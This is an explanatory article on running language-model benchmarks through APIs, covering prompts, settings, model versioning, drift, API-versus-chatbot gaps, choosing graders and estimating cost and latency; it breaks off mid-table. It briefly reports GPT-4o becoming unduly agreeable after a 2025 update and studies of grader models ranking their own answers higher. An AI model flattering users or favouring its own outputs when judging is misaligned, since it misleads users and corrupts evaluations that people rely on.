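# Choosing a language model for a benchmark, and how changing API versions affect the results

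## How a benchmark is run through an API

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models or to check whether a model has some ability or unwanted behavior. Many of the models they most want to test are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) on servers it controls. The researcher therefore sends every question over the internet and pays for every answer. The questions go through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to a model run by someone else. The company that runs the model is called the provider. The provider is usually also the developer, but Amazon has served OpenAI's models since June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

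### One question, from file to score

GPQA Diamond, a well-known test of advanced science knowledge, is a simple example. It is a file of 198 multiple-choice questions, with four options each, and the correct answers. A script creates a prompt by inserting one question into a template that tells the model what to do and how to present its answer.

Prompts vary even between implementations of the same benchmark. *Why benchmarking is hard*, a post by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, compares four public implementations of GPQA Diamond, all of which word the prompt differently. One prompt ends with an instruction to think step by step. Another specifies the exact format of the last line, so that the script can find the answer there, and adds a system message, a standing instruction that comes before the question.

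The script then puts the prompt into a request. The sample request in OpenAI's guide to reasoning models has three parts: a model name (`gpt-6.2-astra`), one setting (a reasoning effort of "low") and the text of the task. Models read and write text as tokens, which are often parts of words, and providers bill by the token.

Developers sell models in families, and the model name specifies which variant to use. Variants usually differ in size, price and speed. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* presents Astra as the most intelligent variant of that family and Luna as the fastest and cheapest, with Sol and Terra in between. Anthropic has a similar range in Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a hundred times what OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Luna at its release in September 2026.

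A model name can also be a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a name that, according to the provider, refers to one fixed version of the model. An alias is a name that the provider can later point to a newer version. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025), a catalogue of common mistakes in software that calls language models, replaces the alias `gpt-4o` with the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` in one line of example code. A date in the name suggests a snapshot, but a name without a date can be either. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists `claude-sonnet-4-5` as an alias and `claude-sonnet-4-6` as a snapshot.

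The two settings that most often matter are temperature and reasoning effort. Temperature controls how random the choice of each next token is, and it ranges from 0 to 2 in Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints*, part of an open API specification. Reasoning effort guides how much the model reasons before it answers. If a script omits a setting, the API or benchmark code uses its default. The default temperature ranges from 0 to 1 among the four GPQA Diamond implementations, and OpenAI varies the default reasoning effort by model.

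The request goes to an endpoint, an address where one provider serves one model. The same model can have several endpoints, and they are not always interchangeable. When Epoch AI ran popular open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, scores differed by provider for every model it tried. Some providers returned empty or truncated answers. In one case the reasoning effort setting did not reach the provider correctly, so "low", "medium" and "high" performed the same.

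API users can't see most of what happens on the provider's side. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe a model name as a route to a service that the provider configures at the moment of the request. The configuration includes the model's weights, and can also include hidden instructions, misuse classifiers (programs that screen requests or answers), default settings, serving software and hardware. The servers also process many customers' requests together in batches. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded.

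The model produces its answer token by token. A reasoning model first writes reasoning tokens to work through the problem. OpenAI hides these from the customer but bills them as output, and says a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands. If the researcher has set a low output limit, the model can reach it while still reasoning, and the API then returns an "incomplete" response with no visible answer. An answer can also be missing because of a refusal. Claude Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline a request, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that the API reports this as a successful response with the stop reason "refusal". A script that checks only for error codes will mark both cases as wrong answers, although the model never gave an answer.

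The next step is grading. For GPQA Diamond, a few lines of pattern matching are usually enough to find the chosen letter and compare it with the right one. SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding, runs the model's code against a suite of software tests. SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, uses another language model to judge whether the answer is correct, and tau-bench uses one to play a customer. These are called helper models, to distinguish them from the model under test, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of helper can have a sizable effect on the score.

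The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point, and a few lucky or unlucky answers can noticeably change the score. Evaluators therefore repeat the test and average the results; Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. When it tried different prompts and temperatures with the open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but it saw similar variation even without changing the implementation. A gap of four or five points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

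Some gaps are larger. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspected that the evaluation settings differed but could not confirm it, because evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature they used. Epoch AI has since found that developers' scores on this benchmark match independent runs, but discrepancies are still hard to trace when settings are unreported.

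### What can differ between two runs

Suppose a researcher runs the script in March and a colleague runs the same file in September. The table lists what may have changed in between, starting with the parts the researchers control most.

| What can differ | Who decides | What the researcher can know |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, settings, model name, type of API | The researcher | Everything, if the script keeps a log |
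| Grading rule | The researcher | Everything |
| For agents: supporting software and test machines | The researcher | Nearly everything |
| Helper model | The researcher picks it, a provider serves it | As little as about the model under test |
| Defaults for omitted settings | The provider | Whatever the documentation gives for each model |
| Model weights; the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | The provider | The model name and any announcements |
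| Hidden instructions and safety classifiers | The provider | Very little, apart from refusals |
| Serving software, hardware, routing between machines | The provider | Response times, error messages, an occasional announcement |

Some discrepancies between scores come from the researcher's own choices rather than the provider, and these choices can change a score a great deal. The effect is clearest for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps with the help of tools. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold, the software that operates an agent, changes results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The type of API matters too. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, found a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench between its own API and the widely copied Chat Completions format. The researcher's computers can also affect results.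 On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, Anthropic found that a strict memory limit can kill a task over a momentary spike that a looser limit would have allowed. Two researchers can find such differences by comparing their code and logs.

Outsiders depend on announcements to learn what has changed on the provider's side. Providers generally announce new models and retirements, and sometimes less visible work as well. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had optimised its serving software and that GPT-5.2 now ran about 40% faster with the same weights. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. It had released both models three days earlier. Any image benchmarks run on them in those three days measured the bug along with the model, and the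 model names did not change after the fix.

Much else changes without notice. Anthropic says it keeps the weights behind a model ID fixed, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. Customers cannot see when these changes happen, and they have to trust that the weights are fixed because they cannot inspect them.

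OpenAI has offered a partial view of its systems through the "system fingerprint", a code returned with each response that identifies the configuration used. Ristea and Mavroudis sent identical requests for two months in spring 2026 and collected 37 different codes for a single dated snapshot of GPT-4o, the steadiest of the six model names they tested. The codes are evidence that the configuration changed, but OpenAI does not publish exactly what they mean, and they do not show whether the answers changed too. OpenAI has deprecated the field, and its newer Responses API does not return it.

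### New versions, undisclosed changes and run-to-run variation

People use the word "drift" for at least three different things, which call for different remedies.

An API alias can move to a new model version. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI pointed its alias `chat-latest` at the newest model in ChatGPT, as it does regularly. A script that used this name on 6 October and again on 8 October tested two different models. Using a snapshot avoids this problem. If that isn't possible, researchers can record which model the alias stood for. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), for example, reports that `gemini-flash-latest` stood for Gemini 3.5 Flash and `deepseek-chat` for DeepSeek-V4-Flash throughout data collection in July 2026.

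An undisclosed change is harder to deal with, because the model's name stays the same and users get no notice. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis, who describe the update as unannounced, point out that the model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had evaluated it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. This happened in a consumer product, where changes are routine, and it does not show how often dated API snapshots change without notice. Undisclosed changes are one kind of version drift, which is any systematic change over time in the answers behind an unchanged name. Version drift can also be disclosed, as with OpenAI's image fix of September 2026.

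The same request to an unchanged model can get different answers a minute apart, because of random token choice or small numerical differences on the servers. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) had a model rank candidate solutions, then repeated the byte-identical requests the next day. Agreement between the rankings was 0.78, but their plan had required 0.99. In a follow-up, agreement was almost the same between repeats on one day (0.805) as between repeats on different days (0.800), so most of the disagreement was already present within a single day. A researcher who had made only the overnight comparison could easily have mistaken this run-to-run variation for version drift.

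Any of these explanations could account for a lower score on a second run. To tell them apart, researchers need information collected during the first run, such as the exact model name and the spread of scores over several repetitions. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a later researcher can at least go back to the same version. With a closed model, the provider decides whether this is possible. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that incomplete versioning therefore threatens any conclusion based on comparing separate runs.

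Anyone planning a benchmark on closed models must therefore decide which model to use, in which variant and at which settings, when prices within one family can differ by a factor of a hundred. They must also find out whether the score will still be valid when someone repeats the test.

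## What the benchmark's claim requires of the model

How good a model needs to be depends first on whether it is the model under test or a helper, such as a grader. A helper's mistakes add noise or bias to the score, and researchers can estimate how much by comparing a sample of its work with human work. They can then decide how much they would pay to avoid a mistake (the price of error) and accept a slightly worse helper if it saves enough money. They can't make this trade for the model under test, because its accuracy is the finding. A team that tries five models in a pilot and writes up only the best has selected a high score that is partly luck on those particular questions. A team that takes the cheapest model, sees it fail and concludes that AI cannot do legal reasoning has in effect selected a low score. Both teams should have chosen a model to fit the claim before seeing any scores.

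Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) show in *Frontier Lag* that researchers often test weak models. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash to extract data from 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education, at about 7% of the per-token cost of GPT-5.4 mini, their original choice. Using a cheap model for extraction is consistent with their argument because they could check its labels against those of other models and two human coders, and they used 231 hand-coded papers to correct one of their main estimates for its mistakes. No similar correction can turn a benchmark score for GPT-4o mini into one for GPT-5.5 Pro.

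### Four common claims

"Models cannot yet do X" is the hardest claim to support, because a single success by any model refutes it. The researcher should test the strongest models available on the date of the test, preferably from several developers, since the best model overall may not be the best at X. The models should run at high reasoning effort and with the tools a serious user would give them. If they all fail, the researcher has shown only that these models failed with this setup on this date, but that is about the strongest evidence a benchmark can give that models cannot do X.

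Many published papers fall well short of this standard. Gringras and Salahshoor placed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. In the median paper, the strongest model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap between the strongest model tested and the best one available grew by about four points with each year of publication.

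The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Most papers do not say when they ran their tests, so the audit assumes a date 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.8 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.8. Among the 746 papers that give a usable date, the median gap is 3.5 points. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measures the models' age instead of their ability and also finds a growing lag. The newest model named in a medical study was about four months old at publication in early 2023, and about eighteen months old in the second quarter of 2026. Some of that lag is time spent in peer review, which authors can do little about.

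Researchers can word their conclusions to cover only the models they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts instead state conclusions about AI in general. Their audit repeated none of the experiments, so it doesn't show that these conclusions are wrong. They had also expected papers with negative conclusions to use weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no such difference.

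A claim that one model beats another requires comparable settings, though these are not always identical. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, ran each model at its strongest reasoning setting and notes that these settings are not directly comparable across providers. Running every model at its best setting supports a claim about the models at their best, while giving every model the same budget supports a claim about value for money. Readers need to know which approach was used, but they usually can't tell. Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse, only 21.2% state whether reasoning was on.

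The supporting software can also reverse a comparison. In *MARCA*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 52 questions that require searching the web, and checked each answer against a list of facts it should contain. When the models searched directly, GPT-4.1 satisfied 81.5% of the checklist in English and Sabia-4 74.3%. When they could delegate parts of the question to subagents, Sabia-4 led by 83.2% to 77.9%. Sabia-4's lead is not much larger than the variation between runs, but GPT-4.1's lead had disappeared. The claim that GPT-4.1 beats Sabia-4 is therefore too broad unless it specifies that both models search directly.

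The claim that a benchmark separates models is about the test, and supporting it requires models with a wide range of ability, including cheap variants. Almeida and colleagues' scores run from 26% to about 90%, so their benchmark clearly distinguishes weak models from strong ones, but it does not distinguish GPT-5.2 from GPT-5-mini, which both scored 83.7% with direct search in English. A researcher who tests only flagships may find that all the scores bunch near the top and learn little about the benchmark. Testing only cheap models on a hard benchmark can cause the same problem near the bottom.

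### "This is what users get"

To support a claim about users, a benchmark needs to test the product they use, which is often a website or app rather than the API. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts to the API and the chatbot interface within seconds of each other. They tested seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, with five runs each, between March and May 2026. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and the API's answers were slightly more consistent between runs.

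The gap between API and website scores varied enough across models to change their rankings. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but Haiku scored slightly higher on the website. Across the nine benchmarks, the average correlation between the API and website rankings was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. The rankings agreed most where scores were far apart. The correlation was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge with scores from 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where every system scored between 92% and 96%.

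Wang and colleagues tried to imitate the website by adjusting the API request. When they used system prompts that had circulated publicly, the average size of the accuracy gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These figures are larger than 3.4 because they ignore the direction of each gap.) Changing the temperature made no significant difference, and changing the reasoning setting made a significant difference in only one of the cases they tried.

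The team could not confirm that the website and the API served the same version of each model, so part of the gap may come from different models. This makes the gap harder to explain, but it doesn't weaken a claim about users, who get whatever the website serves. A more relevant limitation is that the team turned off personalisation and, where possible, web search. Many people use the website with both on, so even the website scores describe a slightly different product from the one they use.

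A test of chatbots on US voting questions in October 2026 led to a dispute over this point. NPR reported in November that part of the test had run through a developer interface, where, Anthropic said, some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The testers replied that the web interface had given comparable results. Voters who open the chatbot don't use the developer interface, so only web results can support a claim about what they see. Anthropic's objection is therefore reasonable in principle, and the testers' reply is the right kind of answer. How far it settles the dispute depends on whether they put the same questions to the same models through both interfaces, often enough to notice a difference. Wang and colleagues' average cannot replace that comparison, because they did not test voting questions and the API usually made models look better in their data, whereas Anthropic's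 concern was that it had made Claude look worse.

How the benchmark accesses the model could matter here, partly because of web search. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web on 92% of prompts about the 2026 midterms, and Sonnet 4.6 on 95%. A script that sends the same questions without a search tool tests what the model learned in training, which is a poor guide to current candidates and deadlines.

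This dispute has also come up before. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes an earlier test in which a majority of the expert raters judged about half of the models' answers inaccurate. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that representatives of Meta and Google expected the chatbot versions to best reflect their work on voter information, and that Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot before the API. Anyone planning such a test can therefore expect the same objection and should put at least a sample of the questions to the product itself.

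A product can change while it is being tested. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that around 2 February 2026, partway through the study, Google's AI search stopped giving written summaries and returned lists of links instead, more often for election queries than for others. Testing only for accuracy also misses other parts of what users see. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), a study of AI shopping advice, found that the APIs and the matching consumer interfaces differed in whether they displayed sources and which websites they displayed.

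### Why a cheap variant cannot represent its family

Researchers sometimes test a small variant but write about "GPT" or "Gemini". This is hard to defend because the gap between small variants and their larger relatives varied in Almeida and colleagues' results, so readers can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount. The table gives the larger model's lead in percentage points.

| Models compared | English, direct search | English, with subagents | Portuguese, direct search |
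|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 17.5 | 6.0 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash-Lite | 39.8 | 38.4 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Flash | 5.7 | 6.6 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.3 |

With only 52 questions and three runs, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the larger contrasts are hard to explain that way. Delegation to subagents removed about two-thirds of GPT-4.1-mini's deficit and almost none of Flash-Lite's. Gemini 3 Flash came close to Gemini 3 Pro in English but fell far behind in Portuguese, so measuring the gap in one language would have given a badly wrong estimate for the other.

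A small variant does not always do worse. GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5.2 with direct search, although GPT-5.2 is from a later release. In that case, the cheap model's score would have been a good estimate of the expensive model's, but nobody could have known this without running both.

Gringras and Salahshoor tried to measure how much this affects the literature. Their audit found 4,014 papers that could have used a stronger model from the same family, released within 90 days of the one tested. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points on the Epoch index. This figure is fragile because 2,588 of those papers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available, and the audit's dates put the two releases exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's date by one day removes that pair and lowers the median to 8.54. On a second capability index, the median difference is zero. The audit shows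 that thousands of papers used the weaker model, but it is poor evidence of how much that choice mattered.

### Choosing a grader

A cheap model is acceptable when it is used only as a grader, if its grades match human grades closely enough. Grayzel tested this on 200 olympiad proofs that human experts had already graded. Each model received the problem, a correct reference solution and a candidate proof, and gave a score that counted as a pass or a fail.

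| Grader | Same pass/fail decision as humans | Kappa | Rank correlation with human scores | Cost for 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.716 | 0.623 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.664 | 0.660 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.680 | 0.715 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (default) | 84.0% | 0.655 | 0.714 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.568 | 0.676 | $0.71 |
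| Fail every proof | 71.5% | 0 | n/a | $0 |

The last row is a baseline "grader" that rejects every proof. It is right 71.5% of the time because most of the proofs were bad. Kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. By either measure, two of the cheap models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7, one of them at a hundredth of the cost.

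The sample is too small to say which of the top four is best. GPT-OSS's 87.5% was the highest of four runs that averaged 85.1%, and DeepSeek did better than GPT-OSS on the full set of 1,000 proofs. Gemma was measurably worse than both expensive models and cost about as much as DeepSeek, so price alone is a bad guide even among cheap graders. The expensive models were also better at ranking proofs by quality, which matters if the benchmark reports a graded score. Much of the cheap graders' accuracy probably came from having the reference solution. Grayzel cites a study by Naik and colleagues in which cheap graders without a reference solution trailed the strongest models by about 10% in accuracy.

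Other tasks give less encouraging results. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used 540 hand-labelled answers to tune its grading prompt and another 108 to check it. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human labels on both samples but was too expensive for the full study, so the researchers chose Kimi as the best compromise. Kimi graded fluency more strictly than the human annotators did, and the gap varied by language. The researchers therefore warn readers not to rely on small differences in fluency between languages. This warning is sensible because the grader's known error limits which findings the study can support.

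Agreement between two automated graders is much weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares low-cost language models with decision models, an even cheaper kind of grader that reads a whole rubric at once. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. On criteria with a graded scale, however, the two kinds of grader agreed more with each other than with the human labels. A researcher who validated one against the other would have mistaken shared errors for accuracy. Repeatability can also mislead. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small graders whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with human ratings.

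Some graders are unsuitable for reasons other than accuracy. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) finds that several models of 32 billion parameters or more, and a few smaller ones, agree strongly with people. It advises against using models with strict safety training or content filters to judge harmful text, because they may refuse.

Graders may also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models each ranked eight answers to medical questions, including one of their own. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models placed it. This comparison is important because, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out, a model that prefers its own answers may simply have written better ones.

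*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that graders still show self-preference when they work from a detailed rubric, and that familiar-sounding text does not fully explain it. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used three leading models as graders and also tested them, and found no strong sign that graders were more lenient with their own model families.

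Since the size of the bias is hard to predict, the simplest precaution is to use a grader from a family that is not under test. Almeida and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade all 14 models, including itself and three others from OpenAI. Their factual checklists leave less room for the grader's preferences than a general quality rating would, but an outside grader would have avoided the concern. If every good grader is also under test, researchers can use several from different families and report whether the ranking changes with the grader.

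### What small research groups can still claim

The obvious objection to requiring the strongest models in every benchmark is cost. Gringras and Salahshoor themselves warn that if grants do not pay for API access, only a few well-funded laboratories with close ties to industry may be able to evaluate these models properly. Such a requirement would make the problem worse.

Most claims do not require flagship models. A group with a small budget can show that a cheap model *can* do something, which is more useful than showing that a flagship can, because more people can afford the cheap model. The group can also compare the models that a school or clinic would realistically buy, measure whether a new prompt or tool improves a particular model, or build a benchmark and show that it distinguishes between the models the group could afford. In each case, the abstract should name the models and the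 date, and should not extend the finding to AI in general.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) distinguishes a historical measurement from an inference about current systems. The claim "GPT-5-mini answered 62% of these questions in May 2026" will still be true in ten years if the measurement was sound, whereas "Language models struggle with these questions" may be out of date before it is published.

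A group that can afford to run only a cheaper model on the full benchmark still can't show that "models cannot yet do X", but it can check the claim at low cost. It runs the cheaper model on every question, then gives the strongest available model a sample of the questions the cheaper one failed. If the stronger model solves 40 out of 100, the general claim is wrong, and the group has paid for only 100 of its answers. This sample can't be used to compare the two models' overall scores, because it contains only questions the cheaper model failed. A fair comparison needs a subset chosen without regard to either model's answers. Wang and colleagues used a published subset of this kind, which cut six benchmarks from 28,659 questions to 858 and made it practical to run each one five times.

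## Estimating cost and response time before the run

Once researchers know which models their claim requires, a short formula gives a first estimate of the bill:

cost = questions × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose a team wants to run a benchmark of 1,000 questions three times on GPT-6 Astra, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. On average, each call sends 2,000 tokens and gets back 8,000, including reasoning. The 3,000 calls then use 6 million input tokens, which cost $60, and 24 million output tokens, which cost $1,200. The total is $1,260, or 42 cents a call.

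OpenAI charges half as much in batch mode, where the customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later, so the example would cost $630. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same 50% discount. Output makes up 95% of this bill, so misjudging the output length changes the total far more than the same percentage error in the prompt length.

| Change to the example | Standard price | Batch price |
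|---|---|---|
| None | $1,260 | $630 |
| Input doubles to 4,000 tokens | $1,320 | $660 |
| Output doubles to 16,000 tokens | $2,460 | $1,230 |
| Five repeats instead of three | $2,100 | $1,050 |

A higher reasoning effort can more than double the output. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, ran its Intelligence Index (a collection of benchmarks) on GPT-6 Astra at every effort level. The model produced 18.2 million output tokens at medium effort, the default, and 54.3 million at maximum effort. A team that bases its estimate on the default but runs the benchmark at maximum effort should expect about three times the output, which would raise the cost in the example to roughly $3,640.

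### What the short formula leaves out

An output estimate based on the length of a typical answer can be too low. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) examined many runs of reasoning models and reports that hidden reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens. For a run at that median, an estimate based on visible text would be too low by a factor of almost 20. APIs return token counts with each response, so a few trial calls give a much better estimate.

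Caching reduces the cost of input when many requests begin with the same text. The provider can store the processed text and charge less to reuse it. For GPT-6 Astra, storing text costs $12.50 per million tokens and reusing it costs $1, compared with the normal input price of $10. If 1,500 of the 2,000 input tokens in the example were shared instructions, caching would save about $40, or 3% of the bill. The saving is much larger when the shared text is long. A hundred questions about the same 100,000-token report cost $100 in input without caching and about $11 with it.

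These savings depend on timing, because stored text expires. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes at 1.25 times the input price or for an hour at twice that price. Since October 2026, OpenAI has also offered 12-hour storage at 2.5 times the input price. A script should therefore send all its questions about one document before starting the next.

Very long prompts can cost extra. Above 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input price and raises its output price by half. The higher prices apply to the whole request, so a prompt of 270,000 tokens costs $2.70, while one of 280,000 costs $5.60. Claude Haiku 5.5 becomes five times as expensive above 100,000 tokens, and cached text counts towards that limit. Anthropic's larger current models have no such surcharge.

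Tools add fees and tokens. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and bills the search results as input tokens. If each of the 3,000 requests made five searches, the fees alone would be $150. Giving a model access to Anthropic's browser tools adds about 6,600 input tokens to each request, even if the model never uses the tools. Over 3,000 requests, those tokens would cost about $160 at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, before any caching discount.

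Grading can cost almost nothing or a noticeable share of the total, depending on the model. If a grader reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 for each answer, grading all 3,000 answers would cost $1.35 with GPT-6 Luna and $135 with GPT-6 Astra.

Some calls will need repeating. An answer that stops at the output limit costs money even if it is useless, and a second attempt with a higher limit will usually cost more. OpenAI's API returns errors when traffic increases too quickly or the model is overloaded, and the script should wait before it tries again. One of these errors has the same code, 429, as the error for reaching a monthly spending limit, so a script that retries after every 429 will keep retrying even when it has reached the spending limit.

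With these additions, the formula becomes:

cost = questions × repeats × (1 + share repeated) × (fresh input + cached input + output + tool fees + grading)

The budget should have room for a complete rerun, because some errors are found only after the run. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe having to exclude one agent's results, after paying for the evaluation, because they found that its prompt contained examples from the benchmark.

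### Why the price per token misleads

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same list prices and, at maximum effort, had the same score on the Intelligence Index in September 2026. But according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the average task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable. Fable produced 78,000 output tokens per task and Astra produced 27,000. The extra output tokens explain about $2.55 of the difference, and much of the rest is probably input, since Fable tends to work in more steps. On one benchmark of office work, Fable took 60 turns per task and Astra took 24.

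A task can cost more even after a price cut. Anthropic charged 75% less for reading cached text with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, and left the other prices unchanged. Artificial Analysis found that the average task cost 20% more, because the new model used about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Task costs can also rise by less than prices do. GPT-6 Astra's prices are 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but its tasks cost only about 60% more.

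*The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study in which Chen and colleagues made 336 comparisons between models on particular tasks. In about a third of them, the model with the lower list price cost more to run.

The number of tokens in a fixed text can change between versions of a model. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 but kept the price at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. It said the same input could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. The developer Abhishek Ray measured average increases of 32.5% for real coding sessions and 47% for technical documentation, the second of which is above Anthropic's range, according to The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6*.

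The effect on actual bills was smaller. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville looked at customers of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Their costs rose by 12–27% when usage moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, except for short prompts. The customers weren't sending identical texts to both models, so these figures don't isolate the tokenizer's effect. A benchmark team can recount its own prompts with Anthropic's token counter. If a new tokenizer raised every count in the worked example by 35%, the bill would rise from $1,260 to $1,701.

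The safest way to estimate cost and response time is to run a sample of the benchmark's questions on each model at the intended effort level. The sample must be random because hard questions cost more. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, found that token use grew roughly exponentially with difficulty, so a team that bases its budget on the first few easy questions will set it too low.

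The estimate should also use the mean number of tokens per answer, not the median, because the total cost depends on the mean. If nine answers use 5,000 tokens each and a tenth uses 35,000, the median is 5,000 but the mean is 8,000. Such long answers also make small samples unreliable. If the standard deviation of the token counts equals their mean, a sample of 50 answers to different questions determines the average output only to within about 28%, so with an estimate of $1,260, the actual cost could be between $930 and $1,590.

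### Why agents cost more

An agent usually sends the whole history of its work to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the tenth request contains 10,000 tokens. Over 20 steps, the agent sends 210,000 input tokens in total. Over 40 steps, it sends 820,000, almost four times as many.

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured how GPT-5.6 Sol's costs rose with effort level on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. They looked only at tasks that the model solved at every effort level, so the extra spending brought no extra successes. Between the lowest and highest levels they compared, the average number of model calls per task rose from 14.7 to 28.4, input charges from $0.17 to $0.60, and total charges from $0.27 to $1.24. Across all the models and benchmarks they tested, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on such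 tasks.

Turning reasoning off can cost more than using low effort. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and each task cost 4.58 times as much without reasoning. The team ran each agent task only once per effort level, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a cost estimate could be badly wrong if it's based on the assumption that no reasoning is the cheapest setting.

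Agents resend so much text that most of the tokens they use are input. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of finance tasks in the construction industry, used about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens for 40 tasks with five attempts each. At open-weight models' prices, this cost $0.78–$2.98 per model. The same number of tokens would cost about $12 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $57 with Claude Opus 4.8, before caching discounts.

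Caching greatly affects the cost of running agents. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down the cost of coding agents at the prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Cached input made up about 90% of the tokens at low effort but only 27% of the cost, while output made up less than 4% of the tokens but more than half the cost. A budget for agents therefore needs separate figures for fresh input, cached input and output, rather than a single average price per token.

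### Measuring response time

Response time, or latency, has two main parts. Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the start of the response. Output speed is the number of tokens per second after that. Together they give the total:

total latency = time to first token + output tokens ÷ output speed

A reasoning model's first token may be part of its hidden reasoning, so Artificial Analysis also reports the time to the first token of the answer. In its figures for GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's API, this time depends strongly on the reasoning effort.

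| Reasoning effort | Seconds to first answer token | Output tokens per second | Minutes per index task |
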